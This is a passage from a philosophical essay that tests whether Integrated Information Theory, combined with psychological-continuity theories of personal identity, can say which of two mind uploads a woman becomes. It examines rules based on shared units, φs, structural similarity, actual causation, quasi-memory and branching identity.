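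The two histories nevertheless differ under most theories of persistence. A psychological theory normally requires an earlier mental state to have caused the later one in a suitable way. In the copying history, the right-hand upload seems to remember the taxi because the woman took it, which makes that upload a serious candidate for being her. In the coincidence history, the upload has no such connection to her and is a newcomer whose apparent memories are false. The histories also differ under a theory that requires an unbroken causal path. If the woman had committed a fraud on Sunday, there would be at least an arguable case for punishing the right-hand upload in the copying history, but none in the coincidence history.

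If any theory of this kind is right, personal identity depends on something that can vary while T and u stay the same. In that case, we could not determine who the woman became from either the count or the full cause–effect structures at noon.

Some views avoid the argument. If survival requires the living brain, the woman is dead in both histories. If having the same kind of conscious states is enough for survival, both uploads qualify in both histories, which leads to the contradiction that one woman is identical with two different uploads. Chalmers calls this second view extreme and says that most theorists require some kind of continuity or connectedness over time. On a closest-candidate theory, the woman might be the left-hand upload in both histories, since it was already running on Monday. But that verdict depends on what happened on Monday, which the count at noon on Tuesday leaves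 out.

A trace of the copying history does not alter the calculation for either machine if it has no effect on them. One might object that real histories leave traces, such as an invoice in the clinic's office, so T and u would never match exactly. But it would not make sense for the woman's survival to depend on whether somebody kept the invoice.

Logging the count over time would not help either, since the log would read one until noon and two afterwards in both histories. A log of every physical interaction would distinguish them, because it would show signals travelling from the left-hand machine to the right-hand one. But that log would contain causal information that the count leaves out, and we would still need a rule for deciding which causal links preserve a person.

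### Can we find her by elimination?

A proponent of IIT could object that ruling out candidates can itself answer the question. Suppose the left-hand machine is neuromorphic and the right-hand one is an ordinary computer. If the woman can survive only as a substantial subject, the right-hand upload is not her. Only the left-hand upload remains as a candidate, which seems to solve the puzzle.

This would be useful progress and could matter a great deal to someone choosing a clinic. But elimination identifies her only if we already know that she survived. Someone who thinks that people die with their brains will still answer "neither". If the staff carried a sleeping stranger into the room and then destroyed both machines, the stranger would be the only candidate left when he woke up, but he would not be the woman.

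The pattern of counts over time doesn't settle who survives either. According to Tononi and Boly, the main complex breaks up into many tiny ones during dreamless sleep, so the number of substantial subjects in a bedroom can go from one to zero and back to one in a single night. The count follows the same sequence when a clinic destroys a woman's brain and starts one upload of her, and when a patient dies and another patient later wakes up in her bed. Nearly everyone thinks that the sleeper survives and that the dead patient does not, but people disagree about whether the woman survives as her upload.

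A count of zero subjects does not by itself show that a person has died. If it did, storing the woman's record would kill her, but so would a night of dreamless sleep. Anyone who claims that storage kills her but dreamless sleep does not needs a further reason, such as the destruction of her brain.

If both machines are neuromorphic, elimination cannot rule out even one of the uploads, because both pass every test the count provides equally well. The count can add only that they are two subjects and not one, which already follows from one being on the left and the other on the right.

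The divided machine gives the proponent a better case. When the links become weak enough, the whole machine stops being a complex. Perhaps the original subject then ends and two new ones begin, which would make "neither" the right answer. Tononi and Koch make a similar claim about the reverse, saying that if two brains became sufficiently connected, the individual minds would "disappear" and a new "über-mind" would replace them.

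However, they also say that the set of neurons in a person's main complex may change somewhat from moment to moment. If every such change ended one subject and began another, no subject would last long. A proponent who thinks that the woman survives these small changes but not the division has to say how much change a subject can survive, which the exclusion postulate does not specify.

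## Whether IIT can supply its own rule of persistence

A proponent of IIT has to say how long a subject lasts before saying how much change it can survive. The theory's developers suggest that it may last a fraction of a second. Tononi and Boly assume, for illustration, that the units of the main complex are small columns of neurons, which update their state about every 30 milliseconds. An experience is the cause–effect structure of one such state. They write that "being is not happening", meaning that what exists is a structure rather than a process, although the structure is "constantly renewed".

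Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) are stricter about the wording in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, where they write that "an experience" in IIT always refers to the shortest snapshot. If each snapshot lasts 30 milliseconds, someone awake for sixteen hours could have almost two million experiences.

### How a snapshot can seem to flow

This is hard to reconcile with listening to music, where the last note of a phrase seems to follow the others. Tononi and Boly summarise an explanation that Comolatti and colleagues offered in 2025. On this account, at any instant we experience a short stretch of time, running from the "now" back to the "then". We can pick out shorter and longer parts of it, called moments. Each moment seems to point away from itself towards the past, whereas a spot in the visual field stays where it is.

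IIT's proponents find a causal structure with the same properties in a directed grid, a row of units whose connections run in one direction. Grasso and colleagues give the example of three neighbouring units, C, D and E. In an undirected grid, the three together have both their cause and their effect over C, D and E. In a directed grid, their cause is over D and E, while their effect is over C and D, so cause and effect overlap but are shifted along the row. Many such groups contain one another, overlap and join into longer groups. According to IIT, this whole arrangement is the feeling of time passing.

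A brain state lasting 30 milliseconds could therefore support an experience in which a second or more seems to go by. The notes of the phrase would all belong to one structure, in the right order, and nothing in it would move. Tononi and Boly expect to find directed grids in brain areas that deal with sound and movement, but they say there is no clear evidence yet about where the feeling of flow comes from.

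Grasso and colleagues borrow William James's distinction between a feeling of succession and a succession of feelings. The directed grid explains the feeling of succession, but persistence depends on the succession of feelings, because it concerns how one experience is related to later ones.

When the staff load the upload's saved state into a new machine and start it at noon, the copy's first experience already includes a second or so of felt past. It may seem to the copy that it has been listening to a sentence since just before noon, although the machine was off then. Under IIT, the subject in the new machine would have this feeling whether or not it was the woman, so the feeling can't show whether she has persisted.

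### Whether the subject outlasts the structure

IIT's definitions seem to imply that no subject survives a change in its structure. The theory identifies an experience with its cause–effect structure, so a different structure is a different experience. Tononi and Boly say that when they call an experience "mine", they do not mean that a separate entity is having it, still less an autobiographical self. If the subject is nothing more than the experience, it cannot last from one experience to the next.

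The theory's axioms do not supply a rule of persistence either. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* concludes that time, change and a sense of self are not essential to experience, since we can conceive of experiences without them. People also report such experiences after meditation or drugs. Because the axioms cover only what every experience must have, they do not require an experience to belong to a longer life.

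However, IIT's proponents often write as if people persist. "Constantly renewed" could describe one thing that keeps changing, such as a river. Tononi and Boly also say that they cease to exist in dreamless sleep, yet they expect to wake up. And they argue that a decision made many years ago can make someone responsible for what they do today, which would be strange if the person who made it had lasted only 30 milliseconds.

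They do not say how to reconcile these claims. Their list of metaphysical questions that IIT bears on includes meaning, causality, free will and responsibility, but not identity over time. Tononi has announced a book about the theory's metaphysical implications, *On Being*, which they still list as forthcoming.

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) credits IIT with settling the identity of an entity in space, and suggests that coarse-graining, which groups several small time steps into a larger one, could settle its identity in time as well. If the larger step lasts 30 milliseconds, everything within it belongs to one subject, which gives that subject some duration. But we cannot lengthen the step to cover a lifetime, because the exclusion postulate fixes its length at whatever gives the complex the highest φs. We would still need a rule for tracing the subject from one step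 to the next.

### When the main complex moves

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, examine that step by asking what happens to a person's experience when the main complex moves. It can move even if the brain's wiring stays the same, because φs also depends on which neurons are active.

They picture the brain as a network of units joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one unit can affect another. The path distance between the old main complex, C₁, and the new one, C₂, is the smallest number of arrows between a unit in one and a unit in the other:

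p(C₁, C₂) = min d(u, v), where u is in C₁ and v is in C₂

Here d(u, v) is the length of the shortest path between two units. There are three kinds of case:

- **Distance 0:** The complexes share at least one unit. A complex made of units J, K, P and Q might gain L, which could feel like an expansion of awareness. It might instead change to J, I, H and S, keeping only J, which could correspond to a sharp shift of attention.
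- **Distance 1:** The complexes share no units, but a single arrow joins them. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson compare this to a fire that spreads to a new place while burning out in the old one.
- **Distance 2 or more:** The complexes neither share units nor touch. A separate group of units elsewhere in the brain has overtaken the old main complex.

They think we can easily imagine the same self continuing in the first case and, with a little more effort, in the second. The third case leads to a dilemma.

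Perhaps the person stays where they were and a new, larger subject has appeared elsewhere in their brain. Then the person talking to an experimenter might not be the main complex, and researchers could no longer locate someone's consciousness by looking for the highest φs. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson stress that this would be inconvenient but would not contradict IIT. However, the person can stay only if some complex remains in the old place, so this answer fails if the old complex has broken up.

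The alternative is that the person moves to the new complex without passing through anything in between. This could happen if the self were not physical, but IIT would then need a very different metaphysics. A quantum effect could also be involved, but IIT's usual account is about neurons, which are far too large to make that likely. Or the jump might only be apparent. If we divided the 30 milliseconds into much smaller steps, we might see the main complex move through the intervening units one at a time. This last option seems the most promising, but it is hard to reconcile with exclusion, which allows only one time scale to count.

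Even a small move raises a question about timing. Suppose the new complex extends 10 centimetres further than the old one. Light would take about 0.33 nanoseconds to cross that distance in a vacuum, and signals in the brain are much slower. Yet in the current version of IIT, the new structure exists across the whole area at once. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson ask whether millions of tiny subjects exist while the change spreads. They expect IIT's theorists to find a mathematical solution, but there are several to choose from.

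### Five options and an unanswered question

They set out five ways for a proponent of IIT to respond when the main complex jumps:

1. The new main complex is a new subject, separate from any successor of the old one.
2. The person moves to the new complex, by some process that IIT still has to explain.
3. Nobody lasts from one time step to the next, so nothing has to move. Philosophers call this view empty individualism.
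4. IIT changes its account of what exists. Complexes could be useful descriptions or patterns, or several complexes could share a single self.
5. Experience is much simpler than it seems and fits inside a single unit, so IIT does not need complexes to explain how many units contribute to one experience.

The fourth option would let a self spread over several places and times, but Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think that every version of it leaves the conscious self without causal power, because the small units or some other lower level cause everything. Few of IIT's proponents would accept this, since they insist that conscious beings have causal power. The fifth option conflicts with evidence that conscious information comes from many parts of the brain, and with physics, which suggests that the smallest units of nature are very simple.

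Percy and Gómez-Emilsson expect theorists to prefer one of the first three, but do not choose one themselves. In discussions of the problem at conferences in 2024, IIT's theorists did not all agree on the answer.

The third option fits best with what IIT's developers have written. If an experience is momentary and has no lasting subject behind it, there is nothing that must either stay or move. The main difficulty for this option is explaining why we seem to last. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson suggest that successive selves may draw on the same short-term memory, so each has memories of a recent past.

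The dilemma might also never arise in practice, because each main complex in a healthy brain may always overlap with the one before. That would help experimenters, but it would not explain why sharing a unit makes two subjects the same. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson rely on intuition for the easy cases, and that intuition is of little use once there are two machines. If no signal can pass between the machines, there is no path distance to measure.

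In an aside on fission, they imagine that a main complex effectively splits into two at the next time step, and ask, "Which successor complex does the self follow?" They leave the answer to IIT's theorists, but mention one option, which is to borrow a tie-breaking rule that passes over equally good candidates and takes the next largest. In the woman's case, this rule would pass over both uploads in favour of some smaller complex, which nobody would think she had become.

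### Units, φs and similarity

IIT has several tools that someone could turn into a rule for following a subject through time. We can try them on two versions of the paused upload. In the first, the staff restart the old machine and load the saved state into a new one. In the second, they scrap the old machine and start two new ones.

The simplest rule is that a later subject is the same as an earlier one if their complexes share units. By this rule, the original subject in the first version is the one in the old machine, and in the second version neither successor is the original. Anyone who thinks survival depends on hardware may accept both answers.

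The rule fails when engineers divide a machine in half. Every unit in both halves belonged to the original complex, so the original would be identical to both successors. We could require a successor to have more than half of the original units. An equal division would then have no survivor, and an unequal one would have a survivor even if the larger part had only one more unit than the smaller. This stricter rule would also reject the shift from J, K, P and Q to J, I, H and S, which Percy and Gómez-Emilsson treated as an easy case.

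Sharing units is not transitive either. A complex made of units 1 and 2 shares a unit with one made of 2 and 3, which shares a unit with one made of 3 and 4, but the first and last share no units. To get a relation that behaves like identity, we would have to follow a chain of overlaps, and a subject could lose all its original units along the way.

Using units to trace subjects also requires knowing that a unit is the same unit as before. IIT already assumes this when it relates a unit's present state to its next one, so the calculation relies on some identity over time, but only of units. Tononi and Boly hold that only the structure truly exists. A rule based on units would therefore make the survival of something real depend on the survival of units that, on their view, do not truly exist.

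A second rule would choose the successor with the highest φs. IIT might more plausibly imply this rule, since the principle of maximal existence already picks the set with the highest φs. But in both versions of the copying case, the machines start with the same φs. Their surroundings will soon push them into different states, and one may then score slightly higher. If the left machine scored 0.40 and the right 0.39, and the order reversed at the next update, the woman would switch machines after 30 milliseconds.

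The rule also needs a list of candidates. A stranger in the waiting room might have a higher φs than either upload, but that would not make him the woman. We would first have to say which later subjects are her successors, and we cannot determine that from φs.

The principle of maximal existence does not support the rule, because it only determines which of several overlapping sets of units exists. The two uploads share no units, so the principle excludes neither, and both exist. The principle limits each unit to one subject, but a past subject could still have two successors.

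Perhaps we should look for the successor whose cause–effect structure is most like the original's. IIT gives this some support, because similar experiences should correspond to similar structures. Tononi and Boly also point out that no two brains are wired exactly alike, so the same pattern of activity would produce a different structure in each person. A person's structures might therefore share recognisable features, even as their contents change.

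But an exact copy has the same wiring, and therefore the same character. At the start, both uploads have exactly the structure that the staff saved, so neither is a better match than the other. A machine that had the same structure by coincidence would match equally well, although it had no connection with the woman.

Once the uploads diverge, similarity gives implausible answers. Suppose that in the first version, someone covers the old machine's camera just after the restart, while the new machine has the same view as before. The new machine's structure would probably be closer to the saved one. If we followed the closest match, the woman would have moved to the new machine because someone covered the old one's camera. We could avoid this by comparing only the wiring, but then both uploads would be equally close to the saved structure again.

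A proponent of IIT could not explain how a person survives for even a few seconds by appealing to the principle that things with all the same properties are one thing. Applied over time, that principle would identify an experience only with an exact repetition of itself, and people's experiences change from one moment to the next.

### The strongest cause

The most promising tool is IIT's analysis of actual causation, which measures how strongly one event brought about another. Unlike the analysis that counts subjects, it depends on what actually happened. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) explains that φ uses potential cause and effect states, while α, the measure of causal strength, uses the states that occurred. The analysis of actual causation could therefore distinguish a copy from a system that matches the original by coincidence.

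*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) develops the method for networks of interacting units. One of its examples is AlphaGo, a program that defeated human champions at the board game Go. Even with a complete record of AlphaGo's parameters and states, it can be hard to say which part of a board position caused it to choose a particular move.

To measure the effect of an earlier state on a later one, we use:

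α = log₂(p / p_cut)

Here p is the probability of the later state, given the earlier state that actually occurred, and p_cut is its probability after the cut that makes the least difference. A cut replaces an influence with an equally weighted average over every state the earlier unit could have been in. The formula resembles the one for φs but does not multiply the logarithm by p.

We can apply it to a single unit of the upload, which is on when the staff save its state. They copy the unit to the left machine, and the copy is correct with probability 0.99. If the original unit had been off, the copy would have been on with probability 0.01. The average of these is 0.5, so:

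α = log₂(0.99 / 0.5) ≈ 0.99 bits

If the staff make an equally faithful copy on the right machine, its α is also about 0.99 bits, because making the first copy does not reduce the original's causal influence on the second. Comparing α therefore does not favor either copy.

Tracing causes backwards gives the same result. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) defines the actual cause of an occurrence as the earlier state about which the occurrence specifies the most irreducible causal information. For each copy, this is the state of the original unit. Because one event can be the actual cause of two others, actual causation differs from personal identity, which cannot hold between one person and two others.

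Exclusion doesn't settle whether the original unit's effect was the left copy, the right copy or the two together, although Tononi and Boly say that every occurrence must have a definite effect. The probability that both copies are on is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The least damaging cut removes the link to one of them, which lowers the probability to 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495. The result is again about 0.99 bits. Even if we preferred the smallest effect, the left and right copies would be tied.

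In a real transfer, the two copies would rarely be equally accurate. If the right-hand copy were correct with probability 0.95 instead, its α would be about 0.93 bits, and the left-hand copy, with the higher α, would count as the woman's continuation. But it is hard to believe that her survival on the left depends on a slightly better cable.

In the first version of the case, the strongest causal link might not be to the old machine. Suppose the old machine's units keep their state through the restart with probability 0.95, while the transfer to the new machine works with probability 0.99. The new machine would then have the stronger causal link to the original state, and the woman would have left a working machine because the copying equipment was more reliable than the restart.

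Copying also takes more than one step, but the published method focuses on direct causes between consecutive time steps. Suppose the staff read the state, store it and load it, and each stage is correct with a probability of 0.99. Over all three, the final state is correct with a probability of about 0.97, which gives an α of about 0.96 bits. Albantakis and colleagues accept that we can calculate a score over several steps this way, but point out that it ignores what happened in between. If one error changed the stored value and a second changed it back, the score would be the same as if the value had been correct throughout.

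Tononi and Boly describe how to extend the method to an analysis of causal processes, which would link transitions when the effects of one overlap with the causes of the next. In principle, this analysis could follow the saved state out of the old machine, through storage and into each new one. But if there are two copies, it would find two paths.

| Rule | Old machine restarted, new one started | Two new machines started |
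|---|---|---|
| Shared units | Old machine | Neither |
| Highest φs | Tie at first | Tie at first |
| Most similar structure | Tie at first | Tie at first |
| Strongest actual causation | Whichever received the state more reliably | Tie if the transfers are equally reliable |

### Why copied wiring needs a separate analysis

So far, we have followed only the upload's state, meaning which of her units are on. This might capture what she was thinking when the staff paused her. But most of her memories and habits are in the connections between units, and the staff have to copy those too.

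The analysis of actual causation treats a network's connections as fixed. It starts from known transition probabilities and identifies which earlier state caused a later one. If we apply it to the right-hand machine after the machine starts, it will trace each new state to the machine's previous state and to outside signals. It won't show that a technician set a certain connection to a certain strength because the woman once learned to recognise her sister's face.

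Suppose the technician adjusts a unit that usually turns off when its neighbour is on, so that it usually turns on instead. This changes the transition probability matrix, but it need not change the state of either unit at that moment. The formula for α compares the probabilities of states within one matrix, so it has no term for a change from one matrix to another.

In some machines, the connection strengths can reasonably be treated as states of a physical device, such as a set of memory cells. If we included those cells in the network, we could trace their states back to the scan in the usual way. But we would then be describing the machine at a different grain from the one that gives its complex the highest φs, and we would need a way to relate the two descriptions.

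Tononi and Boly outline IIT's own answer, an analysis of causal plasticity. The theory assumes that a system's matrix changes only because of the states that actually occur, which they express as "powers become what powers do". To find out what caused a change, we would choose one set of units as the possible cause and another as the possible effect. We would then measure how the matrix of the second set changed over a series of transitions and weight those changes by α. Tononi and Boly say that this "could" work with the right choice of units and sequences, so it is still a proposal.

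Even a finished method would not identify one of two equally good copies as the continuation of the original. If the technician used one scan to set both machines, the scan would have had the same effect on the wiring of each. The analysis would distinguish both copies from a machine that matched them by coincidence, which neither φs nor similarity can do.

### What follows from IIT and what has to be added

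None of the four rules follows from IIT. The theory supplies the units, the φs values, the structures and the causal strengths, but no postulate implies that any of these makes a later subject the same as an earlier one. A proponent who adopts one of the rules therefore adds a principle about persistence. Only the rule based on shared units avoids a tie when the staff make two perfect copies, because under that rule neither copy is the original.

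If we take the definitions literally, they seem to imply the third of Percy and Gómez-Emilsson's options, that each subject lasts for one state of its complex and no later subject is identical with it. This would answer the puzzle about the uploads, because neither would be the subject who entered the clinic. But even without a scanner, the woman in her own brain a second later would not be that subject either.

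A proponent could accept this about subjects and still believe that persons last. A person might be a long series of subjects, as a film is a series of frames. But the proponent would then need a rule for which subjects belong to the same series. The two uploads raise the original question again, because both could continue the woman's series and the exclusion postulate doesn't determine whether a series can branch.

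IIT's proponents need a rule of persistence if they want to keep their claims about responsibility. Tononi and Boly suggest that we could use causal plasticity to trace someone's present wiring to a decision they made many years before. Suppose that the woman once decided to become a surgeon, and that this decision shaped her brain for the rest of her life. The analysis would trace both uploads' wiring to that decision, but it would also trace it to a teacher's decision to persuade her to study biology, which changed her brain as well. To say which of these decisions was hers, we would already have to know which of the subjects who made them belonged to her life.

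## Psychological continuity as the missing rule

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing about personal identity since the early twentieth century think that a psychological relation makes someone the same person over time. On such a view, the decision to become a surgeon was the woman's own because her later memories, beliefs and plans developed from it. Her teacher's decision also changed her brain, but it didn't give her a memory of making that decision. If philosophers could define the relation precisely, IIT's proponents could use it to say which momentary subjects belong to which person.

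### From memory to quasi-memory

The simplest proposal is the memory criterion, on which you are whoever had the experiences you can now remember. Philosophers often attribute it to Locke, though it is uncertain whether he held it. Thomas Reid made the best-known objection in the eighteenth century. He imagined an officer who had been flogged as a boy at school for robbing an orchard. The officer captured an enemy flag and later became a general. When he captured the flag, he could remember the flogging. As a general, he could remember capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. By the memory criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is impossible, because identity is transitive.

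The usual repair is to allow indirect links. The general remembers something the officer did at a time when the officer remembered being the boy, and this overlapping chain is enough to make the general and the boy the same person. But nobody remembers dreamless sleep, so no chain of memories reaches a person in that state. Many theorists therefore count beliefs, intentions and character as well. You held most of your present beliefs while you were asleep last night, and holding them then caused you to hold them now.

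Joseph Butler raised a different objection, that the criterion seems circular. We can remember only our own experiences, so we would have to know whether the upload is the woman before we could know whether it remembers the taxi or merely seems to.

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, introduced a wider notion that does not have this problem. To remember an event, you must have been aware of it yourself. To "quasi-remember" it, you need only have the same kind of knowledge of an event that someone or other was aware of. Parfit defines an accurate quasi-memory by three conditions:

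1. I seem to remember having an experience.
2. Someone did have this experience.
3. My apparent memory depends causally on that experience, in the right kind of way.

All genuine memories are quasi-memories, but the reverse might not hold. Parfit imagines that surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember a flash of lightning striking both a bell tower in Venice and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul saw exactly this and kept the newspaper that reported it. Jane should conclude that she quasi-remembers Paul's experience. She has no reason to think that she is Paul, because a few copied memories are not enough to make them the same person.

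Unlike ordinary memory, quasi-memory does not guarantee that the experience you recall was your own. Shoemaker points out that if you remember John shouting something, the man you saw may have been John's double. But if you accurately remember shouting it yourself, you cannot be wrong about who shouted. Jane could be wrong about whose experience she recalls, since she might vividly recall a tune and be unable to tell whether she or Paul had heard it.

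We can say that both uploads quasi-remember the taxi before we know whether either is the woman, but their certainty that they were in it doesn't prove that they were. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers doubt that anyone can remove the idea of a particular person from memory so completely. If they are right, explaining personal identity through memory is still circular.

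### How much continuity is enough

Parfit uses "psychological connectedness" for the direct links between a person at two times, such as a quasi-memory of an experience, an intention that someone later carries out, or a belief that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, and he calls it strong if there are at least half as many direct links over a day as most actual people have. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

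Let N be the normal number of links over a day, and c(x, y) the number of direct links from x on one day to y on the next. Then x and y are strongly connected if:

c(x, y) ≥ N / 2

Nobody knows how to count such links, but suppose that N is 1,000 and that an illness leaves a man with 600 links from Monday to Tuesday and 600 from Tuesday to Wednesday. If the losses are random, about 360 links run directly from Monday to Wednesday. This is below the threshold of 500, so the man on Wednesday is not strongly connected to the man on Monday. He is still psychologically continuous with the man on Monday, because he is strongly connected from each day to the next.

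Suppose the clinic's scan is slightly imperfect, and each upload has 980 direct links to the woman as she was the day before. Both pass the threshold of 500. The left upload's links don't reduce the number the right upload can have, because copying a belief doesn't use it up. Even if the scanner lost a different 20 links for each upload, the two would still have 960 in common.

Changing the threshold does not help. Any threshold up to 980 includes both uploads, and any higher one excludes both, along with people who have had a mild concussion. If the right upload had only 940 links, a threshold of 960 would select the left one, but we would have no reason to choose 960 except that it gave a single answer.

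Psychological continuity therefore holds between the woman and each upload, but not between the uploads, since neither inherited anything from the other. Identity cannot hold this way, because if the woman were identical to both uploads, they would be identical to each other. So Parfit adds that continuity amounts to identity only if it has not branched.

### The right kind of cause

The definition of quasi-memory requires "the right kind" of causal dependence, and much depends on what that means. Parfit distinguishes three readings, which give different verdicts on a single upload:

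- **Narrow:** Only the normal cause will do, which for human beings is the continued existence of enough of the brain. The upload does not qualify.
- **Wide:** Any reliable cause will do. The upload qualifies if the scanning and loading are dependable.
- **Widest:** Any cause will do. The upload qualifies even if the procedure nearly always fails and happened to work this time.

The machine that matches an upload by coincidence fails on all three readings, because nothing in the woman's mind caused its states. A harder case is what Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, in which someone rebuilds a person from records such as brain scans, video, writings and the testimony of others. He asks whether a rebuilt Einstein would be Einstein. On the widest reading he could be, if enough of his psychology came from the original through the records. On the wide reading, we would also need to know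 how often such reconstructions succeed.

That extra requirement is hard to defend. Imagine two patients whose uploads are equally accurate. One used a clinic that succeeds 99 times in 100, and the other a clinic that succeeds once in 100. It would be odd if only the first had survived, since the clinics differ in what happened to other patients.

The narrow reading is easier to argue for, because a person's psychology has never yet continued without their brain. But it is unclear how it applies to someone who is already an upload. If a machine saves an upload's state every night and loads it every morning, saving and loading may be the normal cause of that upload's memories. Philosophers who accept a psychological theory disagree about whether a person could move to another brain if a device copied their mental states into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shoemaker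 thinks they could, while Peter Unger thinks they could not.

### Chalmers on whether the upload would be him

Chalmers calls people optimists if they think an upload would be the original person, and pessimists if they think it would not. He gives an argument for each side. The pessimist argues that if DigiDave, the upload, is not Dave while the biological BioDave exists, destroying BioDave should not change that.

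The optimist imagines that each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works in the same way, until after 100 months no living brain is left. Call the result after n months Daveₙ. It is hard to believe that replacing 1% of a brain ends a person's life, so each Dave should be the same person as the one before. By transitivity, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

A critic could say that survival is a matter of degree, so that Dave slowly dies during the procedure. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too. He next imagines the procedure taking hours, then minutes, then seconds. If speed makes no difference in principle, Dave should also survive when surgeons replace his whole brain at once.

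The two arguments have opposite conclusions, so at least one fails. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat non-destructive uploading as fission, with Dave surviving as both BioDave and DigiDave even if he is identical to neither. The pessimist should say that the intermediate stages matter. A ship may remain the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

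Chalmers leans towards a psychological theory and towards optimism about surviving an upload, but says he would hesitate before a destructive one. He is reasonably confident of survival only if the upload is gradual. A 2009 survey asked 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38% said the person survives, and 31% said the person dies. Even among those who favoured a psychological view of identity, 22% said the person dies.

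### Identity that branches

Branching identity is the view that one person can continue as two. Wiley (2023) defends it in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* and cites Michael Cerullo among its other supporters. Wiley argues that people who call the upload "just a copy" have usually assumed their conclusion. They say that "you" will still be looking out of your old eyes, which already assigns "you" to the person with the old body. If we describe both people neutrally, each has a train of thought that follows smoothly from the original's last thought, so neither has priority.

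Wiley avoids contradiction by treating personal identity as a one-way relation from a later person to an earlier one. Each upload can truly say that she was the woman. The proof that the left upload would have to be the right one depended on reversing that claim, which a one-way relation does not allow. But logical identity is symmetric, so this is a different relation under the same name, as Wiley accepts.

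The drawback is that Wiley regards "Who will I become?" as essentially a nonsense question. He recommends asking instead how future people will feel about you. By asking that, the woman could learn that both uploads will regard her past as theirs. But she wanted to know whether tomorrow's pain would be hers, and that question is not obviously nonsense in the ordinary case where nobody has copied her.

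Wiley's earlier *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (2019) based identity on the memories that someone holds in the present moment and required no continuity over time. This would suit IIT's momentary subjects well. However, it seems too permissive, because the machine that matches an upload by coincidence has the same apparent memories at noon. To exclude that machine, we have to ask where its memories came from, which again makes identity depend on the past.

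### Can a person be faxed?

Wiley also compares a person to a type, such as a pattern or a sequence of information, which can have several physical instances. Mark Walker similarly argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading preserves the type but not the "token", the particular instance.

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading can preserve a person only if a person is information rather than a particular object. As a child, he wondered how his father's fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line when the paper was still there afterwards. The machine had sent only instructions for marking a different sheet. Uploading also sends only information, so it cannot send a brain or any other particular material object. If the woman is such an object, she stays behind.

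Books and paintings illustrate the difference. A novel survives as long as some copy does, and no copy is more genuine than the others, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the photographs are. Goldwater thinks that the standard theories of identity, including the psychological theory, treat people like paintings. When supporters of the psychological theory talk about moving memories from one body to another, they often imagine a brain transplant, which moves the original brain, whereas uploading makes a copy of the information in it.

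Goldwater also rejects the step from gradual to instant uploading. A sheet of paper replaced bit by bit might remain the same sheet, but replacing it would not send a fax. Replacing Dave's neurons with circuits is likewise a repair, so its success is not evidence about transmission. This is a good reply when the circuits are inside Dave's skull, but it is weaker when the neurons' work moves by radio to a computer, because something then leaves the original body.

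A supporter of the psychological theory has a more general answer. On Parfit's view, a person is not a separate thing from a brain, a body and a series of connected events. If one set of mental states causes the next in the right way, nothing else has to be transferred. A wave is a particular thing and not an abstract one, yet it crosses a lake without carrying the same water. The comparison makes it easier to accept that a single upload is the woman, but it does not help with two uploads, because a wave that divides around a rock raises the same puzzle.

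If persons are abstract, the two uploads are less troubling at first. Both can be instances of one person without being identical to each other, as two paperbacks can contain one novel. This also fits IIT's count, because there would be two subjects and one person. But the uploads begin to change as soon as they start. Goldwater allows that a book can still be the same book after its author revises it. But if two editors revise it differently, we have to ask which version is the original book, or whether both are. Wiley answers that one type becomes two when the instances diverge. We would then need to explain why the woman did not become a new type whenever she learned something. The natural explanation is that her later states were psychologically continuous with her earlier ones.

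Goldwater does not claim that persons really are abstract. One objection to the view is that abstract objects do nothing. He replies that we could count a person as running because their body runs, and a defender of the view could treat pain the same way. Under IIT, however, pain is the cause–effect structure of a particular set of units. If the left upload is in pain and the right is not, the abstract person is in pain in one instance but not the other, and the woman still does not know what to expect.

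### When the psychology continues without a subject

Nothing in the psychological theory so far establishes whether anybody is having experiences. Suppose the staff load the woman's record into one ordinary computer. The resulting program makes her jokes, keeps her promises and answers questions about the taxi, so it might have all 980 links. But according to IIT, it contains no substantial subject, because such a computer breaks up into many tiny complexes.

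The definition of quasi-memory complicates this case. "I seem to remember" could describe an experience or just a readiness to answer in a certain way. If it describes an experience, the program has no quasi-memories. If it describes only a readiness to answer, the program can quasi-remember the taxi, because the woman had that experience. But it cannot quasi-remember its own first week in the computer, because the definition requires that someone had the remembered experience, and under IIT nobody did. Its beliefs and intentions could still continue, provided that these are dispositions to behave and reason in certain ways.

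Someone who defines psychology by what a system does will therefore say that the woman is psychologically continuous with the program, while someone who requires experience will say she is not. The second definition already requires a subject, so it leaves less for IIT to add.

### Where the memories are kept

The brain needs the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex, to form new memories of events, and it relies heavily on the front of the cortex for planning. If the main complex lies mostly towards the back of the cortex, as IIT's proponents expect, much of this machinery is outside the subject and can influence an experience without being part of it.

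Most of the 1,000 links are also absent from experience at any given moment. While the woman looks for her keys, she is not thinking about her sister, her views on politics or the taxi. Psychological continuity therefore connects whole brains or whole machines, while IIT's subjects are parts of them. To combine the theories, we have to say which psychology belongs to which complex. The obvious suggestion is that a psychology belongs to the complex it normally influences and is influenced by.

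We can test this with a simplified design in which each upload's main complex is connected to a separate unit that stores memories and makes plans. Suppose one machine runs the woman's upload, another runs a stranger's, and the staff swap the two storage units. By the suggestion above, the woman's psychology now belongs to the complex in the stranger's machine, so a psychological theory implies that she has moved there. Someone who thinks that she is the subject will say that she stayed where she was and acquired the stranger's memories. If the staff instead connected both complexes to her storage unit, two subjects would share one set of memories without any copying.

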